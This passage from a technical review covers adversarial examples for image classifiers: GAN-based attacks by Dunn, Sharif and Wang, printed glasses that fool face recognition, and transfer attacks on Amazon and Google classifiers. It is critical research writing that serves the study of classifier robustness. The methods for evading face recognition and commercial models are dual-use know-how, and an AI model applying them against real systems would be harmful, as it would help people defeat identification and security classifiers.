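The coefficient of $\nabla L_{\text{gan}}$ sets how strongly training pushes the image towards realism, and the coefficient of $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$ sets how strongly it pushes the image towards fooling the classifier. Both coefficients depend on how realistic the image is and how well it fools the classifier, whereas the weight $\lambda$ is fixed.

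To see the effect in numbers, take as an illustration the function

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{x} & \text{if } x \le 0,\\ 2 + x & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

It always rises, never falls below 1, and has no jump or kink at zero. For example, two images might be equally realistic, both with $L_{\text{gan}} = 1$, while the classifier gets the first right by a margin of 1 and the second wrong by a margin of 5.

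| | Not yet misclassified | Misclassified by a wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{adv}}$ | 1 | −5 |
| $s(L_{\text{adv}})$ | 3 | 1.007 |
| Slope $s'(L_{\text{adv}})$ | 1 | 0.007 |
| Pressure towards fooling | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 0.007 = 0.02 |
| Pressure towards realism | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1.007 = 1.007 |

The two pressures are equal for the first image. For the second, the pressure towards realism is about fifty times the pressure towards misclassification, so nearly all further training on that image goes into making it look more realistic. Under a plain sum with $\lambda = 1$, both pressures would be 1 for both images, and the generator could keep lowering its loss by making the classification of an already misclassified digit even more wrong.

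The shift depends on $s$ having a floor of 1. If $s(x)$ were $e^x$, the product would be $e^{L_{\text{gan}} + L_{\text{adv}}}$, and its gradient for any one image would point the same way as the gradient of the sum. With the floor, the fooling factor levels off near 1, and further decreases in the product come mostly from the realism factor.

But the product doesn't remove the conflict for images that the classifier still gets right. In the first column of the table, two equal and opposite gradients would cancel just as they do in a sum. This may be why the method also needs an attack rate, $\mu$, which limits how much of the finetuning trains the generator to fool the classifier. The rest uses the ordinary GAN loss. Dunn's group set $\mu$ to 0.1 for the main MNIST tests and for ImageNet. A low rate allows the generator to correct its images between attacks. AT-GAN, which another group developed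 independently, instead penalises the generator for moving away from the image it would have produced before finetuning.

### Results against a certified classifier

The main source classifier was Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST network. People saw the intended digit in about 80% of the images that fooled it, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Song's group, which measured success the same way, had reached 88.8% against the same network, so the finetuned generator was somewhat worse at keeping its digits in the intended class.

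To see how much of the 80% is due to finetuning, Dunn and colleagues also took images from the same GAN before finetuning and kept those that the classifier got wrong. They found far fewer of these, and people saw the intended digit in 66% of the untargeted cases and 58% of the targeted ones.

The rise from 66% to 80% could have happened even if finetuning made the generator draw digits less faithfully. When the classifier makes few real mistakes, a large share of the images left after the selection are digits that the GAN drew wrongly. In the following example of this effect, all numbers except the two success rates are invented.

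| Of 1,000 generated digits | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier disagrees with the intended label | 50 | 500 |
| People see the intended digit | 33 | 400 |
| People see something else | 17 | 100 |
| Success rate | 66% | 80% |

The clearest gain from finetuning is in the number of images that fool the classifier. The generator produces six times as many bad drawings as before, but twelve times as many real adversarial examples, so the success rate goes up.

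To test realism, Dunn and colleagues placed each fooling image among nine from the training set and asked people to find the generated one. Perfectly realistic images would escape detection 90% of the time, since a guess is right one time in ten. The finetuned GAN's images escaped about 50% of the time. Before finetuning, the GAN's images escaped 53% of the time in the untargeted case and averaged between 44% and 52% for the ten targeted classes. Most of the shortfall was therefore already present in the small GAN they started from, and finetuning added little to it.

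They also repeated Song's test, in which people see one real and one generated image side by side. People took the generated image for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Song's images against the same network. The two groups used different GANs and different workers, so the two-point gap means little.

All these figures depend on paid Mechanical Turk workers, and Dunn and colleagues list this reliance first among the threats to their results. They admitted only workers with good records, hid required answers in the instructions, and mixed in images whose labels they knew. About 10% of the work failed the instruction check, and almost none failed the check on known labels. In the realism tests, a bonus for each correct answer nearly doubled the pay, which gave workers a reason to look carefully.

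The attack also works on networks other than Wong and Kolter's. Dunn's group finetuned GANs against four networks trained with another certified method, MixTrain, and against an undefended network of three fully connected layers. They generated about 20,000 untargeted adversarial images for each of the six networks, and the share of one network's images that also fooled another ranged from 1.3% to 67.8%.

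### A contest between generator and classifier

Adversarial training soon stopped Song's attack. To see whether it would stop theirs, Dunn and colleagues ran a repeated contest on MNIST, using the architecture and settings of Madry's classifier. Each round had four steps:

1. Finetune the pretrained generator against the current classifier for 5,000 steps, with the attack rate raised to 0.4.
2. Generate 80,000 images with an untargeted attack and add them to a pool that holds the images from all earlier rounds.
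3. Train the classifier on the whole pool, going through it 30 times.
4. Reset the GAN to its state before any finetuning, and start the next round.

The reset stops the images from getting worse with every round. The generator also starts each round from the same state and must find a new way to fool a classifier that has trained on all the images that fooled it in earlier rounds. Dunn and colleagues found that the generator kept finding new ways to do this.

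The classifier that learned to resist Song's attack had trained for only 300 steps on batches of 64 images, or 19,200 images in all. One round of this contest produced more than four times as many.

Some of the classifier's lasting weakness could come from mislabelled training images. Checking 80,000 images a round by hand would be impractical, so each was presumably labelled with its intended digit. If a fifth of these labels were wrong, as the 80% success rate suggests, each round would add 16,000 mislabelled digits to the pool, and the higher attack rate could have made that share larger.

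Hayes and Danezis (2017) had avoided this problem in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*. They trained a network to produce universal perturbations, which are patterns of noise that each work on many different images and leave the original labels in place. For 20 rounds, they alternated between training this network and retraining the classifier. In each round, the retrained classifier labelled nearly all the existing adversarial examples correctly, but a newly trained attack network then fooled it again. The attack's success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last.

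That result helps in interpreting Dunn's. A classifier can learn to handle the images made to fool its previous version and still be easy to fool with new ones. "Defeating" adversarial training means that the attacker, who moves last, can find new mistakes, not that the old images still work. Hayes and Danezis's old images largely failed against the new classifier, even though it was the same network as the old one with different training.

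Lee and colleagues used a similar setup as a defence. According to the survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021), their classifier takes the discriminator's place in a GAN and trains against a generator of adversarial examples. They report that this makes the classifier more robust, though the survey adds that simply putting adversarial examples in the training set can have a similar effect. The only defence Dunn and colleagues tested was standard adversarial training, and they acknowledge that a later defence might work against their attack.

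### BigGAN on ImageNet

MNIST is an easy dataset for a GAN. To show that finetuning also works on larger images, Dunn and colleagues applied it to BigGAN, a large generator of ImageNet photographs. They used an existing implementation with its usual settings and an attack rate of 0.1. The source classifier was ResNet-152, the most accurate pretrained classifier in PyTorch at the time. It had no defence against adversarial examples, so the experiment tested only whether the method worked at a larger scale. The finetuned generators produced images that ResNet-152 labelled as the chosen class, such as "tabby cat", "slug", "orange" or "church", but that showed something else.

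The images suffered far more than on MNIST. Their Inception Score, an automatic measure of quality and variety, fell from 70 to 12. The score comes from the answers of the Inception classifier:

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(k \mid x)\,\|\,p(k)\big)\Big).$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that Inception assigns to class $k$ for image $x$, and $p(k)$ is the average of those probabilities over all the images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. The score is high when Inception assigns a high probability to one class for each image and the images cover many classes. If Inception assigned each image to one of 12 equally common classes with probability 1, the score would be 12.

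A fall this large probably means worse pictures, but transfer to Inception could also account for part of it. If images made to make ResNet-152 predict "slug" also make Inception predict "slug", then $p(k)$ concentrates on "slug" and the score drops towards 1, even if every picture is sharp. The score alone can't separate this effect from poor image quality.

Human labels are even more necessary here than on MNIST. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) had five people judge unaltered images from DeepMind's own BigGAN, all of which the classifier under test had already given the intended label. On average, the majority rejected 53 of every 192 images (28%) because they did not see the intended class.

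### Return to a fixed generator

In 2020, Dunn's group went back to keeping the generator's weights fixed. Their method adds small amounts to BigGAN's activations, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next, while BigGAN generates an image. Changes in the early layers alter coarse features such as an object's shape or position, and changes in the late layers alter fine texture. The search starts with a tight limit on the total size of the change and relaxes it until the classifier gives the chosen wrong class. This takes about a hundred steps and roughly a minute per image, whereas the finetuned generator needs only one pass.

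Each fooling image has a counterpart from the same latent code that the classifier gets right, and comparing the two can reveal what the classifier relies on. In 2021, Dunn and colleagues tested this on classifiers in which they had planted faults. For example, they trained one to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under clouds. When they searched for images that changed its answer, the sky became cloudier in 67% of the attempts that started from a palace and clearer in 73% of those that started from a castle. The fault was harder to expose in a classifier that told mugs from cups by which side the handle was on, where the rates were 15% and 16%.

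Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on a GAN can also miss faults, because GANs often fail to reproduce some of the variety in their training data. For example, one classifier had learned to associate leaves with oranges and their absence with lemons. The search removed leaves from oranges in 69% of cases but added them to lemons in only 11%, most likely because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves. Dunn and colleagues are less concerned about realism. They argue that if a classifier recognises a crude picture of a palace but changes its label when clouds are added, it has a fault even though the picture is unrealistic.

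The 2020 experiments also showed that adversarial training against pixel perturbations made classifiers more robust to changes in BigGAN's last six layers but less robust to changes in its first six. Robustness here is the average size of the change needed to make a classifier fail, so higher numbers are better. For the last six layers, an ordinary ResNet-50 failed at 7.4, while two adversarially trained ResNet-50s failed at 141 and 102. For the first six, the ordinary network failed at 89 and the adversarially trained ones at 33 and 29. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine texture, so it depends more on coarse features, some of which are just as unreliable.

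Dunn's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Testing deep image classifiers using generative machine learning*, presents the finetuned generator and the altered activations as ways to test classifiers before people rely on them. Newer generators have since replaced GANs in much of this work. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human evaluations and found that variational autoencoders, a simpler kind of generator, were good enough for MNIST. On ImageNet, diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise step by step, produced more valid images that the classifier got wrong. *VENOM* (2025) also favors diffusion models over GANs for unrestricted adversarial examples, because they are more stable and produce better images.

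## AGN and AT-GAN: two other generators trained to fool a classifier

Other groups trained networks to produce adversarial examples before Dunn's did, but most of those networks only perturbed existing images. Baluja and Fischer's adversarial transformation networks take an image and return a slightly altered copy that a chosen classifier gets wrong. AdvGAN and the generative adversarial perturbations that Poursaeed's group published in 2018 also use a trained network to perturb images. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) points out that such methods require only that the perturbation has a small norm, and that it may cover the whole image. The results therefore belong to the smaller set $\mathcal{A}_p$, where a certificate can rule out an attack in advance. Dunn and colleagues call this the key difference from their own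 generator, which can succeed where small perturbations provably fail.

### Glasses that mislead face recognition

Sharif and colleagues developed adversarial generative nets (AGN) to create an attack that a person could wear. Someone standing in front of a camera can't edit the image's pixels but can put on glasses with a printed pattern. The pattern has to fool the face-recognition network without attracting attention. There is no formula for what ordinary glasses look like, so AGN uses a GAN to learn this from examples.

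AGN's training data came from 26,520 images found through web searches for eyeglasses. A classifier picked out 8,340 that showed only glasses on a white background, and the colours and textures of those glasses were copied onto one fixed frame shape. A GAN first learned to generate these patterns in the ordinary way. Its generator then trained against both the discriminator and a fixed face-recognition network, which received photographs with the generated glasses pasted on.

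Each update to the generator combines two gradients, one for realism and one for fooling the network:

$$d = \kappa\, d_{\text{real}} + (1-\kappa)\, d_{\text{fool}}.$$

The method scales both gradients to the length of the shorter one before adding them, so neither can dominate just because its loss is on a larger scale. But the scaling doesn't help when the gradients point in opposite directions, which is the problem Dunn's group later found with adding two losses. Sharif and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.25. If the gradients are exactly opposed, fooling then outweighs realism by three to one, and the glasses look less real with every step. This fits their observation that longer runs produced conspicuous glasses, which is why they stopped training as soon as the network was fooled, or after one pass through the data at the latest.

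They attacked four face-recognition networks. Two were built on VGG, a large network, and two on OpenFace, a compact one. Each pair had one version that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. With the glasses added digitally, every attempt to avoid recognition succeeded. Attempts to pass as a particular other person always succeeded against the 10-person networks, and succeeded 88% and 90% of the time against the two 143-person networks.

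Three members of the team then wore printed versions of the glasses. On average, the networks failed to recognise them in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the group's earlier attack, which adjusted the colours directly without a GAN. Impersonation worked in about 70% of frames, compared with 31% for the earlier attack, though the wearer sometimes had to try several people before finding one they could pass as. In an online study, 301 participants marked 47% of the AGN glasses and 61% of the real ones as real designs.

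These pictures are unusual among adversarial examples because the change is large but confined to the glasses, and the true label is whoever is wearing them. The attack can therefore exceed a small norm bound without judges having to label the image.

The glasses also give some evidence about whether different classifiers fail on the same inputs. Glasses made for the VGG networks fooled the matching OpenFace networks in 63% (10 people) and 88% (143 people) of attempts. Ordinary glasses, generated by the GAN before the attack, fooled those OpenFace networks only 14% and 22% of the time, so most of the effect comes from the attack. Glasses made for the OpenFace networks fooled the matching VGG networks in 10% and 12% of attempts, compared with 3% and 5% for ordinary glasses. The 10% and 12% rates represent about 3 successes in 30 attempts and 7 in 60, which are too few to conclude much.

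### From glasses to whole digits

Sharif and colleagues adapted AGN to MNIST by training ten GANs, one for each digit, and then training them further to fool a classifier with 99.48% test accuracy. The intended label of each image is the digit its GAN first learned to draw. Even without an auxiliary classifier, using a separate GAN for each digit gives some protection against drawing the wrong one. For example, the discriminator for 3s was trained without real 8s, so it may well classify an 8 as fake.

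The ten generators produced 600,000 images, of which the classifier got 8.34% wrong, judged by the intended label. To keep the digits that people could probably read, Sharif and colleagues gave each of these images an automatic score,

$$D(x)\; p\big(f(x) = y\big),$$

which is the discriminator's realism score multiplied by the probability that the attacked classifier gives the intended digit. They kept the top 10%, or 5,004 images.

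Dunn and colleagues describe this as a success rate of 8.34% that falls to 0.83% after filtering for readable digits. But the filter was set to keep one image in ten, so it would have left 0.83% whether the roughly 50,000 misclassified digits were all clear or all scribbles. Sharif and colleagues report no check of the digits by people, so the share of generated digits that are both misclassified and readable could be anywhere from zero to 8.34%.

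The score also favours mistakes that the classifier nearly got right. Since the classifier has chosen another digit, the intended one must have a probability below 50%, and the score is highest when the probability is close to that limit. If the classifier labels two equally realistic 3s as 8, but gives "3" a probability of 49% for one and 1% for the other, the first scores 49 times higher. The filter therefore tends to discard legible digits that the classifier gets confidently wrong, which are the more serious failures.

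Dunn's group compares these figures with its own 80%, but the 8.34% is a share of all generated images, while the 80% is a share of only those that had already fooled the classifier. The closer comparison is with Dunn's contest between generator and classifier, in which the share of all generated images that fooled the classifier rose to over 80% in the early rounds. By that measure, Dunn's generator still fooled its classifier far more often, although nobody checked those images' labels either.

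### How AT-GAN moves a generator

In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) train a generator to fool a classifier without using a discriminator during the attack. The name stands for "Adversarial Transfer on Generative Adversarial Net", where "transfer" means moving a trained generator to a new task, not testing its images on a second classifier. They also ran that test, with mixed results.

The method has two stages. In the first, an ordinary GAN with the gradient penalty and an auxiliary classifier learns to draw images of a requested class. In the second, the attacker makes a copy of the finished generator. The original stays fixed, and the copy trains to fool the source classifier while staying close to what the original would have drawn. For every latent code $z$ and intended label $y$, the aim is to

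$$\text{minimise } \|G_{\text{original}}(z,y) - G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)) = t \neq y.$$

Gradient descent can't easily enforce such a condition exactly, so in practice Wang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum, $L = \alpha L_a + \beta L_d$, with

$$L_a = \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p\big(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)) = t\big)\big],$$

$$L_d = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G_{\text{original}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\|_2\big].$$

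The first term is the fooling loss from Song's targeted search, averaged over latent codes. The second is the average distance between the two generators' images, with a little random noise $\rho$ added to the original generator's images. The weights were $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ for MNIST, and $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$ for CelebA. A very large $\beta$ would allow only tiny changes, making the method resemble an ordinary perturbation attack on generated images.

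For example, a latent code might make the original generator produce a slanted 3. The copy receives the same code and label, and training pushes it towards an image that the classifier classifies as an 8 but differs as little as possible from that slanted 3.

Wang and colleagues call AT-GAN's results "non-constrained" adversarial examples, and use "unrestricted" only for images like Song's, which come from a search near a starting latent code. Their definition of non-constrained examples requires only that the oracle and the classifier disagree about the generator's output, so AT-GAN's examples are also unrestricted in Song's sense. They also call AT-GAN the first generator to make adversarial examples directly from any latent code, but Sharif's digit generators already did this, though much less reliably.

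### Do the images follow the distribution of real data?

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that, under ideal conditions, AT-GAN's images have almost the same distribution as real ones. They argue that a perfectly trained GAN reproduces the real distribution, and that the attacking generator's distribution approaches the GAN's as the largest distance between the two generators' images shrinks to zero.

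The results in the AT-GAN paper show that the conditions can't hold. Model A, one of the paper's ordinary MNIST classifiers, misclassifies 0.9% of real digits. If AT-GAN's digits and labels followed the real distribution, Model A would misclassify about 0.9% of those too, but it misclassifies 98.7%. The two distributions can therefore share at most 2.2% of their probability, which is the 0.9% of real digits that Model A gets wrong plus the 1.3% of AT-GAN's digits that it gets right.

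The proof treats a small change in the images as if it were a small change in their probabilities. But the penalty controls the Wasserstein distance, which is small whenever each image moves only a short way, even if the probabilities change completely. So AT-GAN's images can stay close to ordinary generated ones while being almost entirely images on which the classifier fails. This is a reasonable aim for an attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the images are as realistic as real data.

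### Success rates against the source classifiers

In the February 2020 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN on MNIST, CelebA and Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used four source classifiers, Models A to D. Models A to C are convolutional, and D is a smaller, fully connected network. For CelebA, they used a plain convolutional network, a VGG and a ResNet. They trained each classifier in four ways: normally, on one-step perturbations, on perturbations made for other networks, and on PGD perturbations as Madry's group recommends.

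The table gives results for classifiers trained in the last of these ways, which should be the hardest to fool with perturbations. The last three columns are success rates.

| Source classifier | Error on real images | PGD | Song's search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 0.9% | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| MNIST, Model B | 0.9% | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, Model C | 1.0% | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
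| MNIST, Model D | 1.5% | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Model A | 10.5% | 30.2% | 82.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, plain network | 2.4% | 11.4% | 89.8% | 99.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet | 2.5% | 10.5% | 90.6% | 98.5% |

AT-GAN has the highest rate in every row. Models A and C are the most informative of the MNIST classifiers. PGD still fools Model D 81.1% of the time, so that model's adversarial training evidently didn't work. Against normally trained classifiers, though, PGD often does slightly better than AT-GAN, such as 100% versus 98.7% on MNIST's Model A. Song's search also beats AT-GAN on several of the Fashion-MNIST classifiers trained on weaker perturbations.

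AT-GAN makes 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for Song's search. Like Dunn's speed estimate, this figure excludes the time spent training the generator.

### Dunn's criticisms

Dunn and colleagues discussed AT-GAN in 2019, before this version appeared. They objected that the distance penalty keeps the generator from producing truly unrestricted images, yet doesn't ensure that an image lies within any fixed distance of a realistic one. They expected this to make the attack less able to get around defences against small perturbations.

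The penalty doesn't guarantee that every image stays close to its starting point. It applies to the average distance and has a finite weight, so any single image can move a long way if that helps to fool the classifier. Wang and colleagues note that their targeted images don't keep the shape of the digits they started from.

The restriction seems to matter less than Dunn's group expected, at least against adversarial training. Model A resists 94.1% of PGD attacks with a max-norm bound of 0.3, but AT-GAN fools it 91.4% of the time. The choice of norm probably helps AT-GAN. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. Turning ten black pixels white gives only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, although each pixel changes by 1. AT-GAN's penalty is Euclidean, so redrawing a small part of a stroke adds little to it, and training on PGD perturbations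 doesn't prepare a classifier for that kind of change.

Ten white pixels can also turn a 3 into an 8. This strengthens Dunn's other main criticism, that Wang's group assumed, without asking people, that every image kept its intended label. The 2020 version still reports no human labels and instead shows sample images, with red borders around the unrealistic ones from Song's method or AT-GAN. Wang and colleagues observe that Song's method needs human evaluation because an auxiliary classifier can't ensure that an image is realistic, but a small Euclidean distance can't ensure that either.

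The AT-GAN paper offers indirect evidence that its generator draws the digit it is asked for. It uses t-SNE, a technique that places similar images close together on a flat map, to plot 5,000 real images together with 5,000 adversarial ones for each attack. With AT-GAN's images, the classes formed separate clusters, much as they do for real images alone, while the other attacks' images mixed the classes together. If AT-GAN had often drawn a good 8 when asked for a 3, we would expect some of its "3s" to appear among the 8s. But the classes also mixed on the map for PGD, even though a digit under PGD noise normally keeps its class for a human reader. The map therefore reflects overall resemblance between images, and it could easily miss a small change that turns one digit into another.

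The success rates in the table are best read as upper limits. When Song's and Dunn's groups asked people about MNIST images that had fooled a certified classifier, people judged that 80% to 89% still showed the intended digit. If the same held for AT-GAN, its 91.4% success rate against Model A would fall to between 73% and 81%. AT-GAN would still be a strong attack, but it might no longer beat Song's search, depending on how many of the search's images also no longer showed the intended digit.

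Dunn and colleagues also pointed out that AT-GAN had been tested only on ad hoc classifiers, whereas they had attacked certified ones and gone beyond MNIST to ImageNet. The 2020 version partly addresses this by including standard forms of adversarial training and images of clothes and faces as well as digits, but it includes no certified classifier and nothing on the scale of ImageNet. Dunn's generator kept finding new mistakes round after round as the classifier was retrained. Wang and colleagues didn't retrain a classifier on AT-GAN's images and attack it again, so it is unknown whether the penalty would stop their generator from finding new mistakes too.

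## Where the assumption of shared failures comes from

Sharif's group tested its glasses on face-recognition networks it had not attacked, and Dunn's group likewise tested its digits on other classifiers. Both had reason to expect some success, because experiments from 2013 to 2016 had found that a perturbation made for one classifier often fools another. Those experiments are now dated, since most of the classifiers were small, few had any defence, and many of the perturbations were large by today's standards. But later researchers working on GAN-made images based their expectations on these results.

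### Across networks and training sets

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give a chosen wrong label, then tested the altered images on other networks. They measured the size of a change as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

Two of their MNIST networks differed only in having 100 or 200 units in each hidden layer. Of the images made for the larger network, 20.3% also fooled the smaller one, and 6.6% of those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one. Random noise more than one and a half times as large as the adversarial changes fooled neither, so even these low rates are evidence of shared failures. Some of the other rates are not evidence of shared failures. For example, a linear classifier with a very strong penalty on large weights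 misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the smaller network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

To see whether the training data mattered, Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves. They made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half and tested them on two other networks. They also tested versions with larger changes to the images in the same direction.

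| Target network | Smallest perturbation (about 0.06) | Enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different layer sizes, same half | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other half | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% is not far above the 2.1% of unaltered test images that the target misclassified. The 43% is much stronger evidence, because the two networks shared no training images. Changing the training data reduced transfer more than changing the layer sizes did.

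Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which are very rare among all numbers but lie close to every one of them. This would explain why an attacker can find an adversarial example near almost any image, but not why two networks would fail at the same points.

### Similar linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions of input space. If a classifier is roughly linear, any large enough perturbation that points even partly along its gradient will raise the loss. Classifiers trained for the same task should also learn similar weights, even from different samples of the data, so a direction that harms one should harm another. These classifiers should also tend to choose the same wrong class.

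To test this prediction, they made MNIST adversarial examples for a deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They then tried these examples on a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The softmax classifier is linear apart from a final step that turns scores into probabilities. The RBF network scores an image by its closeness to learned centres and is much less linear.

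On images that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When both classifiers in a pair were wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network agreed with it 54.3% of the time. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives the transfer rate, which is the share of the maxout network's errors that the other classifier also got wrong. It was about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network.

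The order is what the linear explanation predicts, but 54.3% is still high for a classifier that is supposed to be different, since guessing among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network also behaves partly linearly, because it agreed with the softmax classifier at a similar rate. They acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes. Classifiers may also agree because some digits look alike. A classifier that gets a 4 wrong will often answer 9, whether it is linear or not.

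They also tested twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random starting points and other random choices during training. With a max-norm bound of 0.25, the networks' combined answer was wrong on 91.1% of inputs perturbed to fool all twelve, and still wrong on 87.9% of inputs perturbed to fool only one.

### Across types of classifier

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the tests beyond neural networks. They used five types of classifier on MNIST: deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the training images most similar to it.

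They first trained five classifiers of each type on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Adversarial examples transferred between any two logistic regression classifiers at rates above 94%, and between any two deep networks at rates of at least 49%. Transfer was less common within each of the other three types.

They then trained one classifier of each type on the same 50,000 digits and compared the types with each other. Images made for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which classifier the images were made for. The deep network was the hardest, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. A vote among all five classifiers did not protect reliably, since images made for logistic regression fooled it 44.14% of the time.

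Papernot and colleagues set out to test whether transfer is consistently strong across machine learning, but the lowest rate they found was 0.82%, which makes the results hard to call consistent. The attack on decision trees changed the images about a tenth as much as the other attacks did, which may explain some of the low rates. They also didn't compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. A decision tree compares individual pixels with thresholds, so changing every pixel by up to 0.25 could alter many of its answers even if the direction of the change had nothing to do with the source model.

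The same paper made transfer look like a practical threat. The attackers sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon and another hosted by Google, and trained their own logistic regression classifier on the answers. Adversarial examples made to fool this substitute also fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%, even though the attackers did not know what kind of classifier either company used.

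### Untargeted and targeted attacks on ImageNet

MNIST has ten classes and very simple images, so transfer might have occurred only on easy datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer between five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16). They chose 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. The table gives perturbation sizes as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the range of results across pairs of networks.

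| Perturbation | Size | Result on a network it was not made for |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | Wrong on 0–16% |
| Untargeted, large | About 23 | Wrong on 61–95% |
| Random noise | About 24 | Wrong on 14–33% |
| Targeted, large | About 23 | Chosen class on 0–4% |
| Targeted, made for the four other networks together | About 30 | Chosen class on 11–46% |

Large untargeted perturbations transferred easily, even between networks with quite different designs. For example, images made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 82% and 79% for images made for the other two ResNets.

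Targeted images made against a single network almost never made other networks predict the target class. But the networks' wrong answers weren't independent. When two networks both misclassified an untargeted image made against VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. With 999 possible wrong labels, chance agreement would be about 0.1%.

These two results are compatible. An untargeted attack can produce whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and that class is to some extent the same across networks. For the targeted attack, Liu and colleagues chose classes far in meaning from the photograph, such as "sea lion" for a pug. Steering one network to such a class evidently relies on details that other networks don't share.

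Attacking several networks at once made the images transfer much more often. Untargeted images made to fool four networks also fooled the fifth 94% to 100% of the time, with smaller perturbations of about 17. This supports the earlier objection that Song's auxiliary classifier steers the search away from images likely to transfer.

The attack also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service with its own list of labels. The researchers judged that 76% of the targeted images made for several networks received irrelevant labels, and that 18% received labels close to the chosen class. For targeted images made for VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%.

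Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. This is a problem for the linear explanation, because the networks evidently didn't have nearly the same weights. A weak version of the explanation could still hold. If two gradients had a cosine of 0.05, the target's loss would at first rise a twentieth as fast as the source's, and a perturbation twenty times as large could make up for it. Liu's large perturbations were about 15 to 19 times the size of the small ones. This argument is only rough, because the gradients change over such distances.

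Their explanation was that the networks' decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, lie close together. They varied a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one random. The region where the label stayed correct had a similar shape for all five networks, and along the gradient, the first wrong label for all three ResNets was "orange". Only VGG-16 had a small hole in its correct region. VGG-16 alone would misclassify an image in that hole, which fits the poor transfer of the small perturbations. However, this evidence covers only one two-dimensional slice of the space around one photograph.

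### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Many other explanations followed. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten in *RobustBlack*, but object that researchers tested most of them with large perturbations or on undefended targets. A robustly trained classifier cut one strong attack's success rate from 87.39% to 2.17%.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much room two classifiers' failures have to overlap. They looked for perturbations at right angles to each other that all fool the source. There is a simple limit on how many can point partly along the gradient. If each has a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, their number $k$ satisfies

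$$k\,\alpha^2 \le 1,$$

because the squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. For example, 25 directions can each have a cosine of 0.2. Each is then only a fifth as effective as the gradient direction, so it must be about five times as long to have the same effect.

They used MNIST perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 5, and averaged the results over many images.

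| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random perturbations from the space they span: source fooled | 99% | 80% |
| The same perturbations: target fooled | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks therefore share a large region of inputs on which they fail. The convolutional networks share far fewer directions, but random mixtures of the directions still fool the target more than half the time.

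Tramèr and colleagues then measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. For two ordinary networks, an adversarial perturbation crossed the source model's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the target model's boundary was on average 0.32 from the source's along the same line. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries.

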